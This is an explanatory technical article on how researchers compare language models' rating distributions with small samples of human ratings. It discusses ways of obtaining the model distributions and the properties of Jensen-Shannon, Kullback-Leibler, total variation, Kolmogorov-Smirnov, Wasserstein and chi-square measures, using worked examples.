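# Comparing Language Models' Rating Distributions with Human Ratings: Divergence Measures, Per-Item Tests and Small Samples

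## What is compared, and where do the two distributions come from?

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers now use these models for jobs that people used to do, such as labelling posts as hateful or harmless, testing a questionnaire before real respondents see it, and estimating how a group of voters would answer a poll. To check whether this works, they put the same questions to the model and to a group of people and compare the answers. If every question has a right answer, they can count the model's mistakes. But many questions have no right answer, and people disagree about them even when they pay attention and understand the instructions. For example, they disagree about whether a fake watch is still a watch, or how likely it is that an accident on the highway slowed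 the traffic. To match people on such questions, a model has to reproduce the whole pattern of their answers.

An *item* is one question, sentence or scenario that both people and the model rate. The *rating scale* is the ordered set of K possible answers, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The *human distribution* of an item is the share of its n human raters who chose each rating. The *model distribution* is the probability that the model gives to each rating. Researchers can sometimes read these probabilities directly. Otherwise, they have to estimate them by collecting m answers from the model and counting how often each rating occurs.

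Twelve people rate one item on a five-point scale. The counts for ratings 1 to 5 are (0, 1, 1, 3, 7), so the human distribution is (0, 0.08, 0.08, 0.25, 0.58). The model rates the same item twelve times and gives it a 5 every time.

### Why a mean or a majority label is not enough

By majority label, the model is right about this item, since 5 is the most common rating for both the people and the model. This comparison ignores the five people who chose something else. Their ratings do affect the mean, which is 4.33 for the people and 5 for the model. But a group in which eight people choose 4 and four choose 5, and nobody has any real doubt, also has a mean of 4.33 (own calculation).

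The mean is most misleading when raters split into camps. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, point to an older data set that averaged the judgments of two or three annotators per item. If one annotator finds a conclusion very likely and another finds it very unlikely, the average is a medium likelihood that neither of them chose. In their own data, 25 to 30 people rated each of 210 conclusions from 0 to 100, and every conclusion with a medium average had a wide spread of ratings.

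Adding a measure of spread helps, but it can still miss differences between the distributions. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no label that 20% of annotators choose but a model predicts at 80%. The two distributions are opposites, yet their variances are identical. Comparing the distributions rating by rating avoids both problems.

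### The human distribution is a sample

The twelve people in the example represent a larger population, and their ratings give only rough estimates of the shares in that population. Seven out of twelve is 58%, but a 95% confidence interval for the population share runs from about 32% to 81% (own calculation, Wilson interval). Nobody in the example chose 1. Even if 22% of the population would choose it, there would be about a 5% chance that none of twelve people did (own calculation).

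How much this matters depends on n, which varies widely between fields. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, took their human answers from a survey of about 60,000 American adults and sorted the respondents into twenty demographic groups. Each group has roughly 3,000 people on average, so the standard error of a share near one half is about one percentage point. With twelve people it is 14 points (own calculation). *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, runs its models on a small sample of respondents but estimates the human distributions from the full data set to reduce this error.

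Studies of language and text annotation usually have only a few annotators per item. Ni and colleagues kept items with more than three labels each, and they formally treat the share of those annotators who chose a label as the probability that any annotator would choose it. One of their test sets consists of items on which the annotators disagreed. If they split three to two, the "true" share is 0.6, and a sixth annotator would move it to 0.5 or 0.67.

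The human shares vary from sample to sample, so they will differ somewhat from the model's even when nothing is wrong with the model. Significance tests take this variation into account. A test starts from a *null hypothesis* of no difference, which here means that the people's ratings and the model's ratings come from the same distribution. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a gap at least as large as the one in the data. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the model matches people.

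The meaning of the null hypothesis depends on how the researcher got the model distribution. If the researcher can read the model's probabilities directly, and all of the probability is on 5, the null hypothesis implies that everyone in the population would choose 5, and a single human rating of 4 refutes it. But the researcher may have only twelve answers from the model, all of them 5. A model that gives a 5 with probability 0.78 still produces twelve in a row in one run out of twenty (own calculation). The answers are therefore compatible with a model that gives other ratings about a fifth of the time, and the five people who did not choose 5 are much weaker evidence of a mismatch.

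### The adjective-noun ratings

*Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) uses a data set with small human samples, about twelve ratings per phrase. Each item is a question such as "Is a fake watch still a watch?", and people answer on a five-point scale: definitely not, probably not, unsure, probably yes, definitely yes. The data set pairs 102 nouns with twelve adjectives and leaves out combinations that make no sense, so it covers 798 of the 1,224 possible phrases.

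Linguists call six of the adjectives (artificial, counterfeit, fake, false, former, knockoff) privative, because the noun tends not to apply to the thing described. They call the others (homemade, illegal, multicolored, tiny, unimportant, useful) subsective, because the noun normally still applies. These labels do not fully predict the ratings. Raters never accepted a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill, but they typically counted a fake watch as a watch, and their ratings of "homemade cat" spread evenly from 1 to 4. There are also 180 phrases that do not occur in C4, a very large collection of web text. Neither people nor models are likely to have seen these phrases before, so they probably cannot answer from memory.

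The researchers think the ratings vary because people picture different things. One rater may picture a fake crowd as paid actors, who are arguably still a crowd, while another pictures painted dummies. In a companion data set, people first read a story of about fifty words that settled such details, and the story was enough to push the answer one way or the other. Without a story, each rater supplies the details. Each rater gives a single rating, so the data contain no information about how sure any one person was.

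The researchers first tried a measure that needs only one rating from the model. They checked whether it falls within one standard deviation of the human mean, after rounding to whole ratings. In the running example the interval runs from 3 to 5, so the model's 5 passes (own calculation). This test is easy to pass. A fixed rule that ignores the noun, and answers "definitely yes" for every subsective adjective and "unsure" for every privative one, beat all the models they tested except Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Because of that result, they turned to full distributions. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, then pointed out that with n = 12, nobody knows how much of a measured divergence is noise from the small sample.

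### Reading off the probabilities of the answers

The most direct way to a model distribution uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway. The researcher writes a prompt that ends where the answer should begin, looks up the log-probability ℓ(k) of each answer option k (for an option of several tokens, the sum over its tokens), and normalises:

p(k) = exp(ℓ(k)) / [exp(ℓ(1)) + … + exp(ℓ(K))]

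Suppose a model assigns probability 0.42 to "definitely yes", 0.12 to "probably yes", 0.06 to "unsure" and the remaining 0.40 to other ways of starting a reply, such as "Well" or "It". Normalising over the three options gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which no longer show that the model had a 40% chance of starting its reply with something other than an option.

Reading the log-probabilities takes very little compute, one pass over the prompt or at most one per option. It involves no sampling, so the same prompt gives the same distribution each time, as if m were infinite. But it requires access to the log-probabilities, and Ross and colleagues left out GPT-4 and other closed models because these were not available. Some providers disclose only part of them. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, note that OpenAI's interface returns only the twenty most likely tokens,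 so an unlikely rating may get no value. They tried two fixes: restricting the model's vocabulary to the valid options, and reading the probabilities after a fixed opening such as "My answer is".

A model's rating distribution can be free of sampling error and still depend heavily on how the answer options are presented. Ahnert and colleagues showed models the options in four ways, as letters or full text and in the original or reversed order, and checked whether the most likely answer stayed the same. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.27 when they read first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they made the model produce one answer in a fixed format.

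A deeper objection, which Ross and colleagues raise against their own method, is that it isn't clear whether a model's answer probabilities should match the frequencies of answers in a population. The model estimates each answer from one set of background assumptions, while the human distribution arises mostly from differences between people. If everyone in a population is 70% sure that a fake crowd is a crowd, they might all answer "probably yes", and the human distribution would be a single spike at 4. If instead 70% of people are certain that it is a crowd and 30% are certain that it is not, there is a spike at each end of the scale. A probability of 0.7 might fairly describe either population, but it gives the right shares of answers only for the divided one.

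Models learn from text by many writers, so where writers contradict each other, a model's probabilities should reflect the share of writers who hold each view. That seems plausible for a model trained only on raw text. It is less plausible for the models used in most comparisons, which developers have also tuned to follow instructions and be helpful. Ahnert and colleagues suggest this tuning as a reason why token probabilities did poorly in their tests, and Ross and colleagues suspect it is why their two best models failed to use "unsure" as people do.

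### Asking repeatedly, and what temperature does

A researcher who can see only a model's answers can ask the same question m times and count how often each rating appears. The model distribution is then a sample, like the human one. If the model answers immediately and the sampling settings are neutral, the proportions approach the normalised probabilities from its log-probabilities as m grows. Repeated sampling therefore gives a noisier estimate of the same distribution and leaves the same doubt about what that distribution represents.

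The sampling settings usually change the model's probabilities. The main one is *temperature*, written τ here. Before drawing a token, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Values below 1 concentrate the distribution on the most likely token, and values above 1 flatten it. At zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always produces the most likely token. The effect on invented probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the ratings 3, 4 and 5 is as follows (own calculation).

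| Temperature | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Chance that twelve answers are all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 98% |

The twelve identical answers in the running example would be surprising from this model at temperature 1 but almost certain at 0.2. The model is the same in every row, so a lack of variety in sampled answers reflects both the model and the temperature. There is no principled reason to treat any one temperature as the right one for imitating a population.

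Published values of m are small. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses five answers at temperature 0.7, Ni and colleagues use ten at 0.6 or 0.7, and Gong and colleagues use twenty. With ten answers, every estimated probability is a multiple of 0.1. The values are small because the requests add up quickly. Twenty answers for each of 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group came to 33,600 requests. More options require more requests. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which studies a choice among 300 airports, estimates that measuring the rare choices by repetition would take thousands of requests per distribution.

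A variant that uses fewer requests has the model write many answers in one reply. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes having the model produce a string of thirty digits, each standing for one respondent. Every digit after the first depends on the digits before it, so these m = 30 ratings are not independent, as ratings from thirty separate requests would be. A test that assumes independence will be off by an unknown amount.

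### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write a chain of intermediate text before they commit to an answer. For these models log-probabilities are usually unavailable, and where they are available they tend to mislead. Write x for the item, z for a chain and a for an answer. The distribution of the model's answers is an average over all the chains it might write:

P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(a | x, z), summed over z

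Reading the probabilities directly after the prompt leaves out the chain of thought, so the resulting distribution comes from a procedure the model does not follow in use. Reading them after one chain gives P(a | x, z) for that chain only. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of chains arrive at "definitely yes" and 30% at "probably yes", and that the model then gives the rating its chain arrived at with probability 0.99. A reading after one chain will show 0.99 on one of the two ratings, even though the answers over many runs divide about 70 to 30.

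Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, found this collapse in a small model that answers questions about images. Singal tested whether the entropy of the answer tokens, a measure of how spread out their probabilities are, could separate false "yes" answers from correct ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, entropy scored 0.90 in a version of the model without reasoning and 0.49 in the reasoning version. It still scored 0.72 in another reasoning model of similar size, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, so the collapse seems to depend on how the developers trained the model. All of these runs used greedy decoding, and sampling might restore some of the spread.

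Researchers can get around this problem by repeating the whole procedure, including the reasoning chain, and counting the final answers. Kamath and colleagues did this thirty times per item for eight reasoning models. For such models, m is necessarily finite. Temperature also gives less precise control than in the table above, because it acts on every token of a long chain. When Kamath and colleagues raised it to get more variety, models often began producing endless strings of random tokens before their answers varied as much as people's do.

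### Varying the context or the persona

Ross and colleagues' theory is that people rate a phrase differently because they picture different situations, and their method is attractive because it also varies the situation in which the model rates the phrase. They had Llama 3 70B Instruct write twelve stories of 50 to 100 words about each phrase and then rate the phrase once in the setting of each story, which gives m = 12. For "fake crowd", the model answered "definitely yes" for a story in which a games company hires people to queue outside a shop, and "probably not" for one in which a small town fills its Christmas market with mannequins in winter coats.

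This method assumes that the model's stories cover the same possibilities as people's imaginations, in similar proportions. For some phrases they clearly didn't. The twelve stories about a fake concert had essentially the same plot. The stories about a "false market" were all set in physical markets, whereas people had presumably thought of economic ones. The model also wrote all twelve stories in one conversation, at temperature 0.6, with requests for a "different" story along the way, so they are not independent draws from any distribution. Generating them took about 400 hours on data-centre graphics processors, or half an hour per phrase (own calculation), and the researchers had the computing resources to do this for only one model. Overall, the stories fitted the human ratings less well than that model's log-probabilities did.

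Personas work on the same principle. The prompt describes a person, for example by age, party or home state, and the model answers as that person would. Ahnert and colleagues simulated real survey respondents one by one and then averaged over subgroups, so m could run into the thousands. This method assumes that the listed traits account for the disagreement. On questions where they don't, different personas may give the same answer, and Kamath and colleagues found that persona prompts did little to raise the variety of answers to the human level.

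### Asking for the distribution itself

The remaining method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each rating. This takes one request and works with both closed models and reasoning models. The percentages are not counts of answers, so there is no m. They also aren't exact like log-probabilities, because a second request may return different percentages. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* averages three replies, rescaling those that don't add up to one and discarding unusable ones.

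A stated distribution can be accurate only if the model has learned facts about the population and can put them into numbers. How the model itself would answer the question doesn't matter. A model that rates the running example 5 all twelve times could still state that 55% of people would choose 5 and 27% would choose 4. In the airport study, Llama 3.3 70B named the same destination almost every time when asked for a single choice, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0. When asked to state a distribution, it included 34 or 35 destinations in a single answer.

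Several recent studies have compared the methods directly. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated answers with eight methods and ten open models, and found that stated distributions best matched the shares in political surveys. Ni and colleagues compared stated and sampled distributions in 120 paired settings, covering hate speech, emotions in posts and preferences between chatbot replies. On a random selection of items, the stated shares were closer to the annotators' in 92.5% of the settings, while sampling was usually better at finding the majority label. The wording may explain part of that result, because the prompt for the sampled answers asked for the *most likely* human label, and a flawless model would give the same reply all ten times. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks, also finds stated distributions more accurate for general-purpose models,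 but sampled distributions tend to be more accurate for models trained on behavioural data. Centaur-70B, one of the latter, came second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

Stated distributions have an advantage for most models, but only at describing people, which is different from responding like them. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the stated distributions of three open models with their log-probabilities on the World Values Survey, and the two had the same most likely answer on only 56% to 68% of the questions. The null hypothesis for a stated distribution is that the model describes the population correctly, while for sampled answers or log-probabilities it is that the model responds like a randomly chosen member of that population. A model can satisfy either of these and fail the other.

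## What does Jensen-Shannon divergence measure, and how does it differ from other distances?

In the running example, seven of the twelve people chose 5, three chose 4, one chose 3 and one chose 2, while all twelve of the model's answers were 5. Several formulas can turn such a pair of distributions into one number. They differ in what counts as a large gap, and they can rank two models differently by closeness to people. None of them accounts for the sampling error in shares estimated from only twelve ratings.

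Let p(k) be the share of people who chose rating k, and q(k) the model's share. The simplest measure is *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ · Σ |p(k) − q(k)|, summed over the ratings k

In the example, total variation is 5/12, or 0.417 (own calculation), because five of the twelve people would have to change their rating to turn the human distribution into the model's. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no rating. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of simulated opinion surveys, equivalently defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Here the event is "a rating below 5", with probability 5/12 for people and 0 for the model. Some papers instead report the Manhattan distance, which leaves out the factor of ½ and is therefore twice as large.

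### From Kullback-Leibler to Jensen-Shannon

Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory and starts from an older quantity, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) · log[p(k) / q(k)]

Terms with p(k) = 0 count as zero. Suppose someone sees ratings drawn from p but doesn't know whether they came from p or q. Each rating k multiplies the odds in favour of p by p(k)/q(k), and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. According to *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Kullback and Leibler introduced the quantity for the problem of telling statistical populations apart, and it is also called "directed divergence".

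In the running example, the two directions of KL divergence give very different values. KL(q ‖ p), which starts from the model, is log₂(12/7), or 0.78 bits, while KL(p ‖ q), which starts from the people, is infinite because three people chose 4 and the model's share of 4s is zero (own calculation). An infinite value would be right for a model that never gives a 4, but twelve answers can't establish that it never does. A single infinite item also makes the average over all items infinite.

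The usual fix is to give every empty rating a small probability, but the result depends on the value used, and there is no basis in the data for choosing one. If the model gets a probability of 0.01 for each of the ratings 1 to 4, KL(p ‖ q) is 1.25 bits. With 0.001 it is 2.60 bits, and with one in a million it is 6.75 bits (own calculation).

Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced measures that stay finite when one distribution has a zero where the other does not. For JSD, the trick is to compare each distribution with the average of the two:

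m(k) = ½ · [p(k) + q(k)]

JSD(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m)

The average m(k) is at least half of p(k) for every k, so the ratio p(k)/m(k) is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most 1 bit. The same holds for q(k). JSD therefore lies between 0 and 1 bit. Swapping the human and model distributions doesn't change it. The full calculation for the running example follows, in bits (own calculation).

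| Rating | People p | Model q | Average m | p · log₂(p/m) | q · log₂(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 1 | 0.792 | −0.257 | 0.337 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.337 |

The JSD is the average of 0.160 and 0.337, which is 0.248 bits. Filling the model's empty ratings with 0.01, 0.001 or one in a million gives 0.185, 0.237 or 0.248, so the choice still matters a little. As the fill value shrinks, however, JSD approaches a limit, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows without bound.

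Suppose a coin toss decides whether a rating comes from one of the people or from the model. JSD is the average amount of information, in bits, that the rating gives about its source. A 2, 3 or 4 must come from a person, since the model never gave those ratings, but they turn up only 5 times in 24. The other 19 times the rating is a 5, which shifts the odds only from even to 12 to 7 in favour of the model. The average is 0.248 bits, about a quarter of the one bit needed to be certain of the source (own calculation).

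In the same guessing game, total variation (TV) determines how often the best possible guesser is right, which is (1 + TV)/2, or 71% here. Lin proved bounds that relate the new measures to total variation and to the probability of guessing wrong. In bits, JSD is never larger than total variation, and for a total variation of 0.417 it must lie between 0.13 and 0.417 (own calculation). Within that range, JSD is larger when some ratings identify the source with certainty.

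For the same reason, JSD is especially sensitive to ratings that one side never gives. If 50% of people and 55% of a model's answers are "yes", JSD is 0.0018 bits. If no people and 5% of the model's answers are "yes", JSD is 0.025 bits, about fourteen times as much, even though total variation is 0.05 in both cases (own calculation). The extra weight is reasonable when people really would never give that rating. But in a sample of twelve, a rating can easily be missing by chance.

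JSD is not a *metric* in the mathematical sense because it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. For example, if one distribution has all its ratings on 4, a second has all on 5, and a third is split evenly between them, JSD is 1 bit between the first and second but only 0.31 bits between each of them and the third. The detour through the third therefore totals only 0.62 bits (own calculation). Taking the square root fixes this, since the direct distance stays at 1 while the two legs become 0.56 each, for a total of 1.12. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, proved that the square root always satisfies the inequality, though their definition differs by a constant factor. Authors who want a true metric therefore report the square root, called the *Jensen-Shannon distance*.

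### One name, four numbers

The choice of logarithm and the choice between the divergence and its square root give four different values for the running example (own calculation).

| | Base 2 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.248 (maximum 1) | 0.172 (maximum 0.693) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.498 (maximum 1) | 0.415 (maximum 0.833) |

Papers use "JSD" for both the divergence and the distance. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the base-2 divergence. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) use it for the distance, and the latter warns in a footnote that most authors mean the divergence. The lowest average divergence among the untrained models in the first paper is 0.453 bits. On a single item, a base-2 *distance*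 of 0.453 would be a divergence of only 0.205 bits (own calculation).

In SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, the function `jensenshannon` returns the distance rather than the divergence, and it uses the natural logarithm unless the user specifies another base. With the default settings, a researcher gets 0.415 on the running example, which is 67% larger than the divergence of 0.248 bits. Its closeness to the total variation of 0.417 is a coincidence. To get 0.248, the researcher has to set the base to 2 and square the result.

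The base of the logarithm also affects similarity scores computed from the divergence. *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how humanlike models' use of language is, defines its humanlikeness score as 1 minus the divergence but does not specify the base. The running example scores 0.75 in bits and 0.83 in nats. In nats, a model that never gave the same answer as any person would still score 0.31 (own calculation).

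Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every divergence by the same constant, so it doesn't affect which model does better. Taking the square root, which gives the Jensen-Shannon distance, can change the ranking when a study averages over items. For example, if model A has divergences of 0 and 0.5 on two items and model B has 0.2 on both, B is closer to the human ratings by average divergence (0.20 against 0.25), but A is closer by average distance (0.35 against 0.45; own calculation). The square root reduces large divergences relative to small ones, so average distance penalizes a few large errors less, relative to many small ones, than average divergence does. Converting a published average from one measure to the other therefore requires the values for each item.

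### Distances that depend on the order of the ratings

Total variation and JSD do not depend on the order of the ratings. Shuffling the labels 1 to 5 in the same way for people and model would leave both numbers unchanged. This can seem absurd on a rating scale, since a model that answers 4 where people answer 5 is surely closer to them than one that answers 1.

Measures that use the order start from *cumulative* distributions. Let F_p(k) be the share of people who chose k or lower, and F_q(k) the same for the model. For ratings 1 to 5, the running example gives 0, 0.083, 0.167, 0.417 and 1 for people, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the model. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* D is the largest gap between the two:

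D = max |F_p(k) − F_q(k)|, over all k

D is 0.417 here, at rating 4. It equals the total variation because all the human ratings that differ from the model's are on the same side, below 5. In other cases D can be smaller than the total variation, but never larger. D is also the basis of a significance test.

The *Wasserstein distance*, also known as the earth mover's distance, adds the gaps up instead of taking the largest. If the answer options have numerical values a₁ to a_K, then

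W = Σ |F_p(a_j) − F_q(a_j)| · (a_{j+1} − a_j), summed over j from 1 to K − 1

*ChronoCulture* (2026), a study of cultural change in survey answers, gives the formula in this form. With a spacing of 1 between ratings, the running example gives 0.083 + 0.167 + 0.417 = 0.667 scale points. Moving the ratings by hand gives the same number. To turn the human ratings into twelve 5s, the person who chose 2 has to move three steps, the person who chose 3 two steps, and the three people who chose 4 one step each. That is eight steps among twelve people, or 0.667 steps per person (own calculation).

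The Wasserstein distance here also equals the difference between the two means, 5 and 4.33. The two are equal whenever one cumulative distribution is at or below the other along the whole scale, and on such items the Wasserstein distance adds nothing to a comparison of means. When the cumulative distributions cross, for example because people's ratings are more spread out than the model's on both sides, the Wasserstein distance is larger than the difference in means.

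Invented cases with no shared ratings show how the measures part ways (own calculation).

| People | Model | JSD (bits) | Total variation | D | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | All 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 5 | All 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All 3 | All 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 3 | Half 1, half 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

When all people give a rating of 5, only the Wasserstein distance distinguishes a model that always gives 4 from one that always gives 1. D depends on the order of the ratings, as the last row shows, but it does not measure how far apart they are. D is lower in that row than in the row above, although the model's ratings are twice as far from people's, because the errors lie on both sides of the human rating and the cumulative gap never exceeds one half.

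The Wasserstein distance's advantage depends on an assumption about how far apart the answers are. It needs the numbers a₁ to a_K, but the people in the adjective-noun study chose among phrases, and the step from "probably yes" to "definitely yes" may not be as large as the step from "unsure" to "probably yes". Suppose all people answer "definitely yes", model A always answers "probably yes", and model B answers "definitely yes" half the time and "unsure" half the time. With equal steps of 1, both models are at a distance of 1 from the people. If the top step is larger than the one below it, B is closer, and if it is smaller, A is closer (own calculation). D doesn't depend on the step sizes, because changing them doesn't change the cumulative shares.

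A Wasserstein distance of 0.667 points is large on a scale from 1 to 3 but small on a scale from 1 to 10. *ChronoCulture* and several other papers therefore divide the distance by its maximum possible value, a_K − a₁, which turns 0.667 into 0.167 on the five-point scale. To interpret "Wasserstein 0.17", a reader needs to know whether it was normalized this way, just as interpreting "JSD 0.42" requires knowing the base of the logarithm.

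### Which measure suits which scale

Most recent papers that discuss which distance to use choose the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and something else for unordered ones. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects KL and JSD for agree-disagree items because these measures treat all mismatches between categories alike. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which measures how much changes to a prompt shift a model's answers to personality questionnaires, gives the same reason. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for age and income, and the Jensen-Shannon distance for gender and education. *Reward Model Perspectives* divides its opinion questions in the same way.

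*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues for total variation when answers have no order. The paper treats it as the unordered version of the Wasserstein distance, because it measures how much probability has to move when every move counts the same. This makes scores on ordered and unordered questions easier to compare than if one set were in bits.

The shared tasks on *Learning With Disagreements* (LeWiDi), in which research teams compete to predict how annotators will divide, arrived at a similar rule after two editions with a different measure. Those editions used *cross-entropy*, −Σ p(k) · log q(k), which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus the entropy of the human distribution. A perfect prediction therefore scores 0 only on a unanimous item, and in the running example it would score 1.55 bits (own calculation). As a result, averages of cross-entropy mix the system's errors with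 the annotators' disagreement. The score is also infinite whenever the system gives zero probability to a label that somebody chose. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 assessment by Rizzi and colleagues, who found several counterintuitive properties in cross-entropy. They considered the Manhattan and Euclidean distances more suitable for questions with two answers, but warned that none of the measures they examined allowed fair comparisons when there are more than two classes.

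The 2025 edition used the Manhattan distance for irony (yes or no) and for language inference, where annotators could choose several labels, and the Wasserstein distance for two data sets with rating scales. The order of the options matters especially when there are few raters. In one of the rating-scale data sets, four annotators rated from −5 to 5 whether two questions were paraphrases. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" they gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. A system that put a quarter of its probability on −4, a quarter on −2 and half on 3 would have a JSD of 1 bit from these ratings, the maximum, because it puts no probability on any rating they gave. Its Wasserstein distance would be 1.25 points out of a possible 10 (own calculation). Four ratings leave at least seven of the eleven options empty, and a measure that ignores order treats probability on an empty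 option the same whether that option is near a rating or far from one.

Leonardelli and colleagues judged the new measures intuitive and robust, but noted that the upper limit of the Wasserstein distance differs between data sets. The winning system had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.746 on sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, and 1.200 on paraphrases. Divided by the length of each scale, these become 0.149 and 0.120, so the system did better on paraphrases relative to the scale (own calculation). The choice of measure also affects how competitors build their systems. One team trained its irony model directly on the absolute differences that make up the Manhattan distance and tied for first place on that data set.

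*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, a study of six data sets, notes that it is still unclear which measures work best in which settings, and proposes new ones based on fuzzy set theory.

There is also a case for JSD on ordered scales, because a model that hedges towards the middle of the scale limits its Wasserstein distance from people. Papers that recommend the Wasserstein distance rarely consider this. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes a ten-point item, related to religion, on which 37% of a group of middle-aged American men chose 10, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5, which the authors call fence-sitting. A model that always answered 5 on a ten-point scale could never be more than five points from people, out of a possible nine.

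Suppose five people choose 1 on a five-point scale, two choose 3 and five choose 5. By Wasserstein distance, a model that always answers 3 is closer to the human ratings (1.67 points) than one that always answers 5 (2.0 points). By JSD, the model that always answers 5 is closer, at 0.38 bits against 0.65 (own calculation). In general, if a model gives a single answer, Wasserstein distance is smallest when that answer is the human median, and JSD is smallest when it is the most common human rating. In a group split into camps, the median can be an answer that hardly anyone gives. If the middle option is "unsure", it may not belong between "probably not" and "probably yes", since it describes a different state of mind. A researcher who wants to know whether a model reproduces disagreement has reason to prefer JSD here.

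Survey options such as "refused" or "don't know" raise a related difficulty because they have no place in the order. A researcher has to drop them or invent a position for them before using D or the Wasserstein distance, but JSD and total variation require neither step.

Some studies report more than one measure. *AcuityBench* (2026), which asks models to rate how urgently a patient needs care on a four-level scale, reports both JSD and the Wasserstein distance. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that agreement measures for ordered ratings should treat 1 and 2 as closer than 1 and 4, yet the measure they propose for such ratings is a binned version of JSD. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the normalised Wasserstein distance and the Jensen-Shannon distance into one score. Although the two have equal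 weights, one can contribute much more to the score than the other. In the running example, the normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.167 and the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.498 in base 2, so three quarters of the combined score comes from the Jensen-Shannon distance (own calculation). The two numbers are easier to interpret separately, because a low Wasserstein distance with a high JSD points to near misses, which the average hides.

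### When two measures give different pictures of the same models

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tested whether language models could stand in for security analysts in surveys. In one of their experiments, six models tried to reproduce the answers of 20 practitioners in an earlier study of security alarms. Each model simulated a group of the same size, ten times over. The researchers then scored the match in two ways. One score was 1 − JSD. The other started from the *chi-square divergence*, which compares the model's shares q with the human shares p as follows:

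χ² = Σ [q(k) − p(k)]² / p(k)

They turned this into a score, 1/(1 + χ²), where 1 again means a perfect match. The models looked close to the practitioners on the JSD score, but most looked poor on the chi-square score, and their ranking changed markedly. The researchers describe JSD as a relative measure of similarity and chi-square as an absolute one. They conclude that models reproduce the general shape of human answers but give too much probability to rare options.

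Part of this contrast comes from the scales alone. In the running example, the same two distributions give a score of 0.75 for 1 − JSD in bits and 0.58 for 1/(1 + χ²). When the differences are small, JSD in bits is approximately 0.18 times χ², so the chi-square score falls about five and a half times as fast as the JSD score (own calculation). Endres and Schindelin also showed that the square root of the chi-square distance approximates their metric. Neither measure is more absolute than the other. A high score on one and a low score on the other can come from the same mismatch, and the gap between them does not measure how good the models are.

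The change in ranking is more informative, because a change of scale alone could not produce it on a single question. Averaging over questions could account for some of it, as with the square root above. The rest has to come from the weight given to rare answers, which is the researchers' explanation. Dividing by p(k) heavily penalizes errors on options that few people chose.

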